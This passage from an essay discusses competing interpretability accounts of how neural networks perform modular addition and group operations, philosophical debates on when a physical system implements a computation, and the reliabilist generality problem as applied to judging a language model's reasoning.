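McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives conditions under which remainders identify a number. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

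When the modulus is 59, a network can't use this method exactly, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that it uses an approximate version. On each circle, neurons pick out a group of answers that lie close together and include the right one. The groups differ from circle to circle, because numbers that are neighbours on one can be far apart on another. Only the right answer is in the group on every circle. If each circle ruled out half of the remaining candidates, six circles would be enough to single out one answer from 59.

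This description doesn't specify how a network works out which group the answer is in. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for exploring a set of linked points. Programmers can implement that algorithm with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the groups very differently, so they claim only that the circuits are the same at this more general level of description.

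The coarser description still makes two testable predictions that "it adds" does not. It implies that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and this closely fitted the results in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention. It also suggests that networks should favour exact remainders when the modulus has factors, and they did so with a modulus of 66.

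A later paper by several of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally at all. They looked at what the first layer of neurons receives from the earlier parts of the network. For one circle, a neuron's input is roughly

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

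where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, the layer receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the layer receives both points separately. In neither case does it receive what the Clock requires, a point that depends only on the total.

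Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found nearly equal shifts in most neurons of both kinds of transformer, across hundreds of trained networks. They also examined one circle in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The neurons' inputs formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation.

This is strong evidence against a simple division into Clock networks and Pizza networks, but some difference remains. Zhong and colleagues' other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. Using this measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart on a statistical scale, compared with 1.35 for their two most dissimilar architectures. The gap for distance irrelevance was much smaller, at 0.21 compared with 1.25.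 They also found neurons in the standard transformers that partly responded to the total itself, as though attention had done some of the multiplication.

A high distance irrelevance doesn't establish that a network uses the Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also got high values from networks that receive the two points separately. The newer results in *Grokking Can Be Steered* therefore don't establish it either. The networks in that paper had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, which is even closer to the Clock's end of the scale than Zhong and colleagues' own example.

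Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same computation depends on which step we ask about. The two descriptions are incompatible on what reaches the first layer of neurons, and the evidence there favours something close to the Pizza. Their accounts of how the network combines several circles to choose an answer are the same, so at that level of detail they describe one algorithm.

### Rearranging five objects

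Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. To combine two rearrangements, you do one and then the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual task, in which a network is trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs and must predict the result for the other 8,640.

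Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn these tasks by a generalised version of the Clock. Each element $a$ has a matrix $\rho(a)$, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. The score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the entries on the matrix's diagonal. This is highest when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula gives twice the Clock's score.

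*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same problem and found a different algorithm, in which the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements fall into five sets of 24 according to where they put the fifth object. If one rearrangement moves this object to place 2, and the next moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, the fifth object ends up in place 4. A network could identify the combined rearrangement from a few such facts without multiplying any matrices.

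The two accounts have more in common than this suggests. One representation of $S_5$ uses matrices that act on five arrows in four-dimensional space, one arrow for each object. The matrix for a rearrangement moves the arrows onto one another exactly as the rearrangement moves the objects, so tracking the fifth arrow is the same as tracking the fifth object. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) based their account on sets of arrows like these, which they call ρ-sets.

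They also tested the ρ-set account by trying to use it to prove how accurate a network is. They used the account to build an idealised version of the network and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds every other score. Then they calculated a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for these differences to overturn, the real network must be right. All 14,400 pairs can be checked directly, so the aim was a shorter proof that relies on the explanation. The ρ-set account gave a meaningful guarantee for most of the networks they trained, but shortcomings in the coset account hindered a similar proof.

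Each of the earlier accounts was partly right. In one $S_5$ network, Chughtai and colleagues' matrices accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in the weights that read in the elements and write out the scores. Their formula accounted for only 59 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 95 to 98 per cent for addition modulo 113. Their account seems right about what the weights encode but wrong, or at least incomplete, about what the network does with it. Cosets come closer to describing that step. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they haven't tested groups whose complexity falls between that of modular addition and that of rearrangements.

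### The same circuit in two models

Chughtai and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 113 also differed from one another. One used circles with frequencies of 16, 30 and 56, and another, trained from a different random start, used 43, 49, 52 and 53. A circle's frequency is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round it. Transplanting neurons between these networks would probably fail, because the neurons would depend on circles that the other network doesn't use. But the networks still seem to have something in common.

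Language models raise the same question. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that the number of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, so a discovery about head 2 in one model says nothing about head 2 in another. He proposes five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond:

- They have the same function, so that removing either one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.
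- They appear at similar points in training.
- They are in similar layers, either by number or as a proportion of the model's depth.
- They have a similar internal structure and similar connections to other components.
- Their weights occupy similar positions in the space of possible weights.

Trott tested the idea on heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads appeared at very similar points in training in models of the same size. The timing was also fairly consistent across sizes, though the heads appeared earlier and developed faster in larger models. Their positions were less consistent than their timing.

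These correspondences needn't occur together, so "the same circuit" can be true in one respect and false in another. Some are also better evidence than others that two circuits use the same algorithm. A similar effect on behaviour doesn't show this, since removing the circles would ruin addition in both a Clock network and a Pizza network. Appearing at a similar time doesn't show it either, since different mechanisms could develop in response to the same training data. A similar internal structure is better evidence. Trott's experiment measured where the heads attend but not the effect of removing them, so it doesn't yet show that the heads have the same function.

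### Does a rock compute?

All these disputes assume that a network computes something definite. Some philosophers have denied this of physical systems in general. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's condition changes from minute to minute as it warms up. If we use "A" for its condition in minutes 1 and 3, and "B" for its condition in minutes 2 and 4, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its moving molecules had the right structure. He concluded that computation depends on how an observer describes an object.

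In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also match what the program would have done in other circumstances. If the program would have gone from A to C after a different input, the rock must have been disposed to do the same, and labeling its states doesn't give it that disposition. Chalmers added that this condition wasn't quite enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial that records the inputs could meet it for any simple automaton. He therefore required the program's states to have several parts, each with its own physical part, and required the physical parts to change according to the program's rules.

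Interventions on a network test this kind of claim about what would have happened. But Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can fit any algorithm to the network even under interventions, which brings back a version of Putnam's problem. Chalmers's demand for separate parts would rule out such maps, but it would also rule out many ordinary explanations, because networks often spread two variables over the same neurons.

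### AND or OR?

Even a device with clearly separate parts and perfectly regular behaviour can fit two programs. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Oron Shagrir described one with two inputs and one output, each between 0 and 10 volts. Voltages below 2.5 count as "low", those from 2.5 to 5 as "middle", and those above 5 as "high". The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

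Suppose we count low and middle voltages as 0 and high ones as 1. Or suppose we count only low voltages as 0, and middle and high ones as 1. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so there are six cases:

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Only low counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
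| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the first grouping, the device computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. With the second, it computes OR. Both descriptions are right about every possible input, so Chalmers's condition doesn't rule out either one. A real example is the neuron in Méloux and colleagues' network that computes NAND with one cut-off and NOR with another.

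Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose. Shagrir chooses by representational content, meaning what the voltages stand for. If high voltages mean that a key is in its lock, and all lower ones mean that it isn't, the device computes whether both keys are in place. To apply this to a network, we would need an independent way to find out what its activations represent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses this information, and changing the activation can make the model mistake an input for one with the property. Méloux and colleagues' neuron carries enough information for both readings, so we have to choose between them using the second and third conditions,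 which depend on what later parts of the network do.

Another proposal is to identify the computation by what the device is for. If an engineer built it to open a safe only when both keys are turned, it is an AND gate. Training plays a similar role for a network, since it keeps changes that improve the output. However, training an XOR network rewards correct answers and doesn't specify what any intermediate neuron should compute. We may therefore be able to say from a network's function that it is supposed to add, and that 94 is a mistake for 36+59, but not whether it is supposed to use the Clock algorithm.

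The proposal that helps most with networks, from Gualtiero Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* (2008), is to look at how the rest of the system uses the output. If the device's output opens a bolt only above 5 volts, then AND explains what the bolt does. If it turns on a lamp above 2.5 volts, OR explains the lamp. Researchers can test a network similarly by varying an activation across its normal range and seeing where later components change their response. The answer won't always be unique, because one output could control both a bolt and a lamp, and many components of a transformer read from the same residual stream.

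Joe Dewhurst, in *Individuation without Representation* (2018), would instead say that the device performs the same computation however we label the voltages. This seems right about the device as a whole. The complete description has three values, and AND and OR each merge two of them. Anyone who knew both simpler descriptions could reconstruct the full table, so AND and OR aren't rivals the way longhand and the two-path account are. They can still mislead, because someone who has only the AND description can't predict when the lamp will turn on.

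### Is there an explanation in the network to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a realist view of these questions. They think a trained network that handles new cases well contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call an ur-explanation, and that interpretability researchers are trying to extract it. A researcher's explanation is good to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. By this standard, the table and the longhand adder are clearly different.

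Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the view with the no-miracles argument, which philosophers have long used to defend realism about science. According to this argument, our best theories make so many successful predictions that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it first to the network, which probably reflects real structure in the world if it predicts new cases well. They then apply it to explanations of the network. An explanation that predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and holds up when researchers intervene, probably matches the structure in the network. They also conclude that each network has only one ur-explanation.

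The no-miracles argument supports the claim that successful explanations are roughly true much better than it supports the claim that only one explanation is true. The AND and OR descriptions of Shagrir's device both succeed completely, and no miracle is needed to explain their success because both are true. The argument also needs a strict standard of success, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps could fit an algorithm perfectly even to untrained models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation match the model at every layer might exclude such cases, but researchers would have to check.

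Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also leaves open how much detail the ur-explanation has. The explanation that matches the activations most closely is the full record of the network's arithmetic. Like Millière and Buckner, they don't think such a record explains much. They accept that how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation depends on the person asking. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's performance needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The best explanation also depends on which concepts the person already has.

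This brings them close to explanatory pluralists such as Williams and colleagues, who expect different purposes to call for different explanations. Pluralists, like realists, can still test conflicting accounts and reject one, for example when the accounts differ on whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Realists can also accept several descriptions of one structure at different levels of detail. The two sides then disagree only about whether those descriptions fit together into a single account.

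Realists should expect rival accounts to merge as researchers improve them. This roughly happened with networks trained on rearrangements and, to a lesser extent, on modular addition. But those networks had only a few layers and learned tasks that mathematicians already understood thoroughly, so researchers knew what kind of structure to look for. There is no comparable theory of how to continue ordinary text, so these results are only weak evidence that accounts of a language model would merge too.

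## What must a judgement of reliability say about the process?

Someone who accepts two true descriptions of the same run still has to say how reliable the run was, and the descriptions may place it in groups with different success rates. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about this since 1979, when Alvin Goldman published *What Is Justified Belief?*

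Goldman wanted to know what makes a belief justified, meaning well founded even if it is false. Having a good reason for the belief isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Arthur, who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but who believes the third only because he hopes it is true. The first two beliefs give him an excellent reason for the third, but he didn't use it, so the third is unjustified. Whether a belief is justified must therefore depend on what caused it.

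Goldman then observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view known as process reliabilism. The process must produce true beliefs well over half the time but needn't be perfect, and Goldman set no exact threshold. Inference needs an extra condition, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. An inferred belief is justified if the reasoning usually leads from true premises to true conclusions and the beliefs it started from were justified.

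Reliabilism is attractive partly because it explains justification using only psychology, causation and truth, without words such as "reasonable" or "good evidence" that would themselves need explaining. But it needs a success rate for the process behind each belief, and a single run of the process doesn't have one.

### Too narrow or too broad

In 1985, Richard Feldman described two ways to choose the wrong process type. Suppose Jones reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. The type "Jones coming to believe on 1 May 2007 that he won the lottery" has one member, so its success rate is 100 per cent if he won and zero if he didn't. With types this narrow, every true belief would count as perfectly justified, including lucky guesses. Feldman called this the single-case problem. If the type is "reading", Jones's belief gets the same rating as one taken from a horoscope, which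 Feldman called the no-distinction problem.

It is easy to find a type between these extremes that gives a sensible verdict about Jones. Conee and Feldman argue that this isn't enough, and set three conditions for a real solution:

- It must be principled. A theory that the "suitable type" of horse wins races is empty if its author decides which horses were suitable after seeing the results.
- It must give defensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified.
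- It must stay true to reliabilism. One could sort all beliefs into "based on adequate evidence" and "based on inadequate evidence", and the first type would probably be reliable. But the evidence would then be doing the work, and the process would be irrelevant.

Goldman's everyday categories fail the second condition. A hasty glance out of the window can justify believing there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. The categories also overlap, since the same glance is a visual process, a perceptual process and an indoor process.

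These conditions don't quite require a single correct type. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, point out that a reliabilist could accept a set of types if all were reliable or all were unreliable. Most philosophers in the debate, including Dutant and Olsson, still look for just one.

### Asking psychology for the type

Alston thought psychology could identify which process to judge, because only one function is actually operating when someone forms a belief. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. One function gives the boiling point of water at that pressure, a broader one gives it at any pressure, and a still broader one also covers other liquids. All three correctly describe what happened in the pot. Similarly, a woman who recognises a maple by its leaves may be using a disposition to recognise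 maples, which is part of a disposition to recognise trees in general.

Alston sometimes suggests choosing the most specific function, so that two runs belong to the same type only if they share every feature that helped to cause the belief. Conee and Feldman object that this makes the process irrelevant. Suppose elm leaves have a distinctive number of tiny notches, say 54. Smith knows what elms look like and recognises one. Jones counts the notches, divides by six because that is his "tree number", and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. Only an elm would have given either of them that input, so both highly specific types are perfectly reliable, and Jones's belief counts as justified even though he reached it by numerology.

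The same rule fails for mathematics. A type of process that always ends in the belief that 17 is prime can never produce a false belief, so under this rule a guess that 17 is prime would be as well justified as a proof.

James Beebe proposed a broader type in 2004. He drew on Marr's levels and required all the runs in a type to solve the same information-processing problem, use the same algorithm, and take place in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. These conditions rule out "vision" as a type, because it covers many algorithms. They still allow types defined partly by irrelevant details, because if a type meets all three conditions, so does a narrower type that includes only its runs on Wednesdays.

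Beebe therefore added a statistical test. Call a type $T$ uniform if no further factor $F$ changes its success rate:

$$P(\text{true belief} \mid T \text{ and } F) = P(\text{true belief} \mid T)$$

The relevant type is the broadest uniform one that contains the run. Suppose a way of recognising trees succeeds 85 per cent of the time overall and 97 per cent of the time at close range in good light. Distance and light then belong in the type, because the success rate varies with them. The day of the week doesn't belong in it if the rate under those conditions is still 97 per cent on Wednesdays.

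### How the statistical test collapses

Dutant and Olsson found that this test excludes far more types than Beebe intended. Let $F$ be the factor "ended in a true belief". The success rate of $T$ and $F$ together is 100 per cent, so $T$ isn't uniform unless its own rate was already 100 per cent. The factor "ended in a false belief" also excludes every type with a rate between zero and 100 per cent. Any type the test selects for a true belief is therefore perfectly reliable, and any type it selects for a false belief always fails, so a true belief that came from wishful thinking would be as justified as any belief could be.

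They considered several repairs. Beebe could count only factors that move the success rate across the threshold for reliability. But with a threshold of 90 per cent, a type that succeeds 80 per cent of the time still splits, because its true beliefs have a success rate of 100 per cent. A type that succeeds 95 per cent of the time also splits, because its false beliefs have a rate of zero. He could instead count only factors that make a large difference, such as 20 points or more. This doesn't help either, because any rate is at least 50 points from zero or from 100.

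A more promising repair excludes factors that one can't identify without referring to the outcome. Wesley Salmon used this restriction in his work on the probability of single events, but Beebe left it out. But suppose Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad method, although it works well where there are many maples. One can identify the factor "near maple trees" without referring to whether Smith's belief is true, so the test can include it in the type, and the type may then be reliable. Dutant and Olsson conclude that the test measures how likely Smith was to be right in those particular circumstances, not whether he used a good method.

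Their last repair allows only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws. This would probably exclude "ended in a true belief" and "near maple trees". But psychology, neuroscience and chemistry classify the same events differently, so a reliabilist would have to explain why one science's categories should be used rather than another's.

Dutant and Olsson also show that the test may select more than one type. Suppose the runs in a type differ in only two ways, whether the light is good and whether the object is close, with these success rates:

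| | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 100% | 100% |
| Poor light | 100% | 0% |

If only these two factors can divide the type, a run at close range in good light belongs to two equally broad uniform types, "good light" and "close". This seems less serious than the collapse. Runs that are both close and in good light belong to both types, and since each type is uniform, these runs must have the same success rate as each type as a whole. The run's reliability is therefore the same under either type. Given Dutant and Olsson's concession about sets of types, a reliabilist could accept both.

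Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, agrees that Beebe's test fails and adds that it can select a type with only one member. He thinks Dutant and Olsson go too far in dismissing every statistical approach, and offers a revised version. Any revision has the difficult task of excluding the outcome and facts closely tied to it, such as the maples nearby, without also excluding good light, which matters precisely because it makes true beliefs more likely.

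### Asking ordinary people

Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats the generality problem as partly empirical. He takes reliabilism to be an account of the everyday concept of justification, so it would count against the theory if people agreed that a belief was justified but either agreed that the process behind it was unreliable or couldn't agree about its reliability. Olsson takes Conee and Feldman to predict the second result.

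Olsson expects people to agree about both, and to give matching verdicts, because they tend to favour the same categories. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that when people name an object, they overwhelmingly choose a word of intermediate generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". They argued that people do this because they want categories that are both broad and informative. If you know that something is a chair, you know that it has a seat and that you can sit on it. You would know almost nothing about its shape or use if you knew only that it was furniture, and little more if you knew that it was a kitchen chair. Olsson suggests that people classify ways of forming beliefs in the same way. Someone who watches Wilma look at a tree in daylight will think of her as seeing a tree, without being prompted to describe it that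 way.

Olsson proposed showing about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs to two groups. One group would judge whether each belief was justified, and the other would judge whether the person had formed it reliably. Martin Jönsson ran a related experiment in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his subjects tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters had formed their beliefs, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements about justification.

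This is good evidence that people can agree on a type without an explicit rule, but weaker evidence that they choose the right one. "She saw it" covers both a clear view and a glimpse through fog, and people regard the second belief as less justified, so they must sometimes use narrower types. In a later paper, Olsson chose the broadest type that is reliable if the narrowest one is, and unreliable if it isn't. Lyons objects that unless something limits how narrow a type may be, the narrowest contains only the run being judged, and once again, a belief is justified exactly when it is true. He also distinguishes a theory of what makes beliefs justified from a theory of what leads people to call them justified. People could agree on a type and all be mistaken about the process.

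Mark Heller thought it unreasonable to ask for a fixed rule. In *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality* (1995), he argued that people use the word "reliable" without difficulty because context makes clear which type they mean. Conee and Feldman accept that this sometimes happens. Suppose Jones says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means.

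But when Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple outside, he may not be thinking about a process, or he may be thinking of the wrong one. Conee and Feldman imagine that Smith identifies a bird after a very brief glimpse in poor light, and Jones concludes that she can't know what it is. In fact, she recognised its song. Jones's context selects "identifying a bird from a glimpse", which isn't how Smith identified it. Context may help to decide how high a success rate someone needs, but it can't decide which process Smith used.

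### Algorithm and parameters

Lyons gives a more detailed psychological proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perhaps the most fully developed of its kind. He defines the relevant type of process by the complete algorithm that produces a belief and the values of any parameters that affect how the algorithm runs.

Lyons illustrates algorithms mainly with multiplication, which a person can do in at least three ways. To multiply 34 by 12, she could look up the answer in a very large table, or start from zero and add 34 twelve times. She could also use the school method, multiplying 34 by 2 to get 68 and by 10 to get 340, and adding these to get 408. All three methods compute the same function. He says psychologists normally have algorithms in mind when they ask whether two tasks involve the same process. Many believe, for instance, that people can read a word aloud either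 by recalling the whole word or by converting its letters into sounds.

A parameter is a psychological variable that affects processing in a systematic way. Examples include how much attention someone is paying, how tired or drunk she is, and how much contrast there is in the image on her retina. What counts as a parameter depends on the algorithm. With repeated addition, 34×98 takes longer than 34×12 because there are 98 additions instead of 12. With the school method, the time depends on the number of digits, and 98 and 12 both have two. With a lookup table, neither the size of the number nor its number of digits affects the time.

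Parameters allow two people who use the same algorithm to differ in reliability. Poor light may give a visual algorithm the kinds of input it handles badly, and drunkenness may make its results more erratic. Lyons thinks of algorithms as partly random, since otherwise the same input would always produce the same result.

#### Where the description stops

Each step in an algorithm is a small function that may need an algorithm of its own. In the school method, one step is multiplying two digits, which a person might do by looking up the answer in memory. Lyons requires the description to continue until it reaches functions that the hardware carries out directly. This gives a definite answer to Conee and Feldman's objection that many functions are operating at once. The broader functions may also be real, but the complete description determines the relevant type.

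That rule prevents the description from stopping too early, but Lyons also has to prevent it from dividing processes endlessly. Any algorithm for recognising animals can be divided on paper into one part that goes from dog shapes to the belief "dog" and another from cat shapes to the belief "cat". If these counted as separate algorithms, every difference in content would create a new type.

His solution is to look at the mechanism. A function is unitary if some mechanism can compute it and no part of that mechanism can compute any part of the function on its own. If no injury could destroy someone's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying her ability to recognise cats, she uses one algorithm for both. He also limits parameters to those that appear in psychological laws. There are laws about attention and image contrast, but presumably none about seeing cows on a Tuesday in Cambridge.

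The limit on parameters also prevents the collapse that defeated Beebe's proposal. Whether a belief is true affects the success rate of any group we put it in, but it doesn't affect the processing that led to the belief, so it can't be a parameter.

#### Who decides which algorithm it was

For Lyons, philosophers can choose to classify processes by algorithm and parameters, but cognitive psychology alone must determine which algorithm someone used. Psychologists already have some evidence about this. Many think that people judge the number of objects in a group by a different process when there are no more than three or four. Many also think that recognising faces differs from recognising other things, though nobody thinks that ukuleles and candles need separate recognition processes.

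This makes it harder to choose a type just to get the verdict one wants, as Conee and Feldman's first condition requires. It also makes the verdict depend on facts that nobody may know yet. Psychologists can rarely check directly whether an injury could separate two abilities, so Lyons regards many of their claims as well-informed guesses about the mechanism. His types are also too complicated to state in full. The process behind recognising a cat, for example, would be something like recognising natural objects by sight, with a certain size of image on the retina, a certain distribution of attention, and more.

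We can compare processes without a full description. If attention improves an algorithm, a careful judgement is better justified than a distracted one, even if we don't know the rest of the algorithm. But Lyons's account gives a unique type only if there are definite facts about which algorithms are in use and which psychological laws hold, and he doesn't argue that these facts always exist.

### What the theory counts as one process

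Suppose someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. Of the 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, she gets only 0×0 and 2×2 right. Lyons says, surprisingly, that her belief that 2×2 is 4 is as unjustified as her other answers. This seems correct, but she would have a perfect record on the narrow type "her method applied to 2×2", so the type must be broader than one question.

Lyons says the same about a birdwatcher who uses one algorithm for every species but is much better with some than with others. On his view, all her beliefs about birds are equally justified unless a parameter explains the difference in accuracy. Some other reliabilists disagree. Lyons has a strong case if justification depends on whether she used a good method. But for someone who wants to know whether a particular bird is a crow, her success rate with crows is more useful.

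Lyons's view has an even odder result in logic. Suppose a person tests an argument by looking for a counterexample for a few tenths of a second, and accepts the argument if she doesn't find one. She will sometimes accept an invalid argument, such as "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained". If her method is reliable overall and the parameters are the same, Lyons counts this conclusion as no less justified than one from a valid argument. He defends this by comparing it with perception, where people already accept that a good process can lead to a justified but false belief.

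Continuous parameters raise a more technical worry. If image contrast can take any value, hardly any two runs will match exactly, and most types will have only one actual member. Lyons replies that one actual run is enough, because a success rate can depend on how the process would perform, as it does on Alston's view. He also suggests grouping nearby values by a method that philosophers settle in advance. The first reply is better, because the second requires someone to decide how wide the groups should be.

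### Does every theory have this problem?

Other philosophers have questioned whether reliabilists need to solve the generality problem. Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that their opponents face it too. Evidentialists, for example, say that a belief is justified if the believer bases it on good evidence. But Arthur had good evidence and didn't use it, so evidentialists have to explain what it means to base a belief on something. Comesaña thinks that any explanation will face the generality problem or something very like it. If evidentialists may take basing for granted, reliabilists may too. He proposed that the relevant type of process is believing a particular thing on the basis of particular evidence.

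Lyons thinks this type leaves out the process, because it ignores how the person got from the evidence to the belief. It also seems to have the same problem as Alston's most specific function, since any such type is perfectly reliable if the belief can't be false.

In *Why the Generality Problem is Everybody's Problem* (2010), Michael Bishop argues from the way people reflect on their own thinking. Most theories allow someone to reason, "I worked this out in a reliable way, so it is probably true." That inference makes sense only if she can connect what she did with a type of process that has a success rate.

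Goldman later went further and argued that the generality problem also arises outside epistemology. Geraldine makes over 80 per cent of her shots in basketball practice, using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry can reasonably conclude that her way of shooting is reliable, although he couldn't describe her grip or how she chooses an angle. Goldman infers that one can correctly call a process reliable without specifying its type in any detail. In *A Defense of Parrying Responses to the Generality Problem* (2017), Jeffrey Tolly also defended such replies, arguing that reliabilists don't need a full theory of which types are relevant.

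These replies weaken the case for preferring another theory to reliabilism, but they don't settle how reliable a particular process is when the candidate types have different reliabilities. Henry's conclusion is safe as long as Geraldine keeps taking similar shots. If she moves to the other end of the court, he has to decide whether the new shot belongs with the others, and her 80 per cent doesn't help him decide.

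### The range of cases

Even if Geraldine's technique is exactly the same for her long shot, we still have to decide which shots to include when measuring its success. Lyons asks what has the success rate, and deliberately leaves open the circumstances in which to measure it.

Alston judged a process's reliability over a wide range of the situations we typically encounter. Conee and Feldman adopt this for the sake of argument but note that it is unclear who "we" are, and whether emergencies or space travel count as typical. Other reliabilists use the person's actual environment, the normal conditions for the process, or the conditions for which it was designed. The choice matters most in thought experiments, such as one where a demon gives people exactly our experiences, all of them false. Their perception is unreliable in their own world but reliable if we measure it in ours.

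How reliable a process is can depend on which of its judgements we count. In a well-known example, Henry sees a real barn in a region full of fake ones. Suppose he classifies 1,000 objects there, including 20 that look like barns, of which 19 are fake. If he takes the fakes for real barns but makes no other mistakes, he is right 98.1 per cent of the time overall but only 5 per cent of the time when he thinks he sees a barn. Lyons uses the overall figure, because Henry recognises barns by the same process as silos and tractors. A traveller who needs a barn to sleep in would want the 5 per cent figure.

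Reliability can change over time. Forming beliefs from weather forecasts is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, so anyone who gives a success rate has to state the period it covers. They also have to state how far back the process goes. When a person remembers a fact, the process might include only the recall or also the way she first learned it.

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2022), Stefan Buijsman argues that reliabilists can't count every possible case. He considers people who form beliefs from the output of an AI system, which is typically reliable over a substantial but limited range of inputs and unreliable over all possible inputs. An app might identify 97 per cent of the birds in photographs from European gardens, but give the name of some European bird for any picture, including pictures of tropical birds and kitchen chairs. Its success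 rate over all possible pictures would be close to zero, yet someone who uses it in a garden in Belgium seems justified in believing its answers.

Buijsman argues that the existing solutions to the generality problem don't let us solve this with a narrower process type, such as "using the app on European garden birds". On Lyons's theory, for example, if the app processes a robin and a toucan with the same algorithm and the same parameter values, the two runs belong to one type, however different the birds are. A finer description of the algorithm wouldn't separate them either, because it would apply to both runs.

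Buijsman therefore restricts the range instead of the type. He would measure reliability over cases with suitably related content and an input similar to the actual one. For a photograph of a robin in a Belgian garden, these might be other photographs of garden birds. This gives the app's user the verdict she would expect, but someone still has to say how similar the inputs must be. If the range is too wide, it includes the kitchen chairs, and if it contains only the photograph she took, Feldman's single-case problem returns.

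## Does judging a model's reasoning require one canonical description?

Most reliabilists look for a single process type whose success rate counts, while researchers who study language models often end up with several descriptions of the process behind an answer. Together, these seem to imply that nobody can say how reliable a model's reasoning was on a particular occasion. The argument goes like this:

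1. Only a process type has a success rate, so we can judge a run only as a member of some type.
2. A run belongs to many types with different rates, so a verdict on it requires one relevant type.
3. The algorithm that produced the answer determines the relevant type.
4. Different descriptions of the algorithm give different types.
5. Several descriptions pass all the tests, and none of them is canonical, meaning privileged over the others whatever the purpose.
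6. So there is no verdict on the run's reliability.

Lyons and Beebe both accept something close to step 3. If the network uses one algorithm that the tests can't identify, the run has a definite reliability that nobody knows. If there is no fact about which algorithm it uses, the run has no definite reliability. Either way, someone deciding whether to rely on the answer can't know how reliable the run is.

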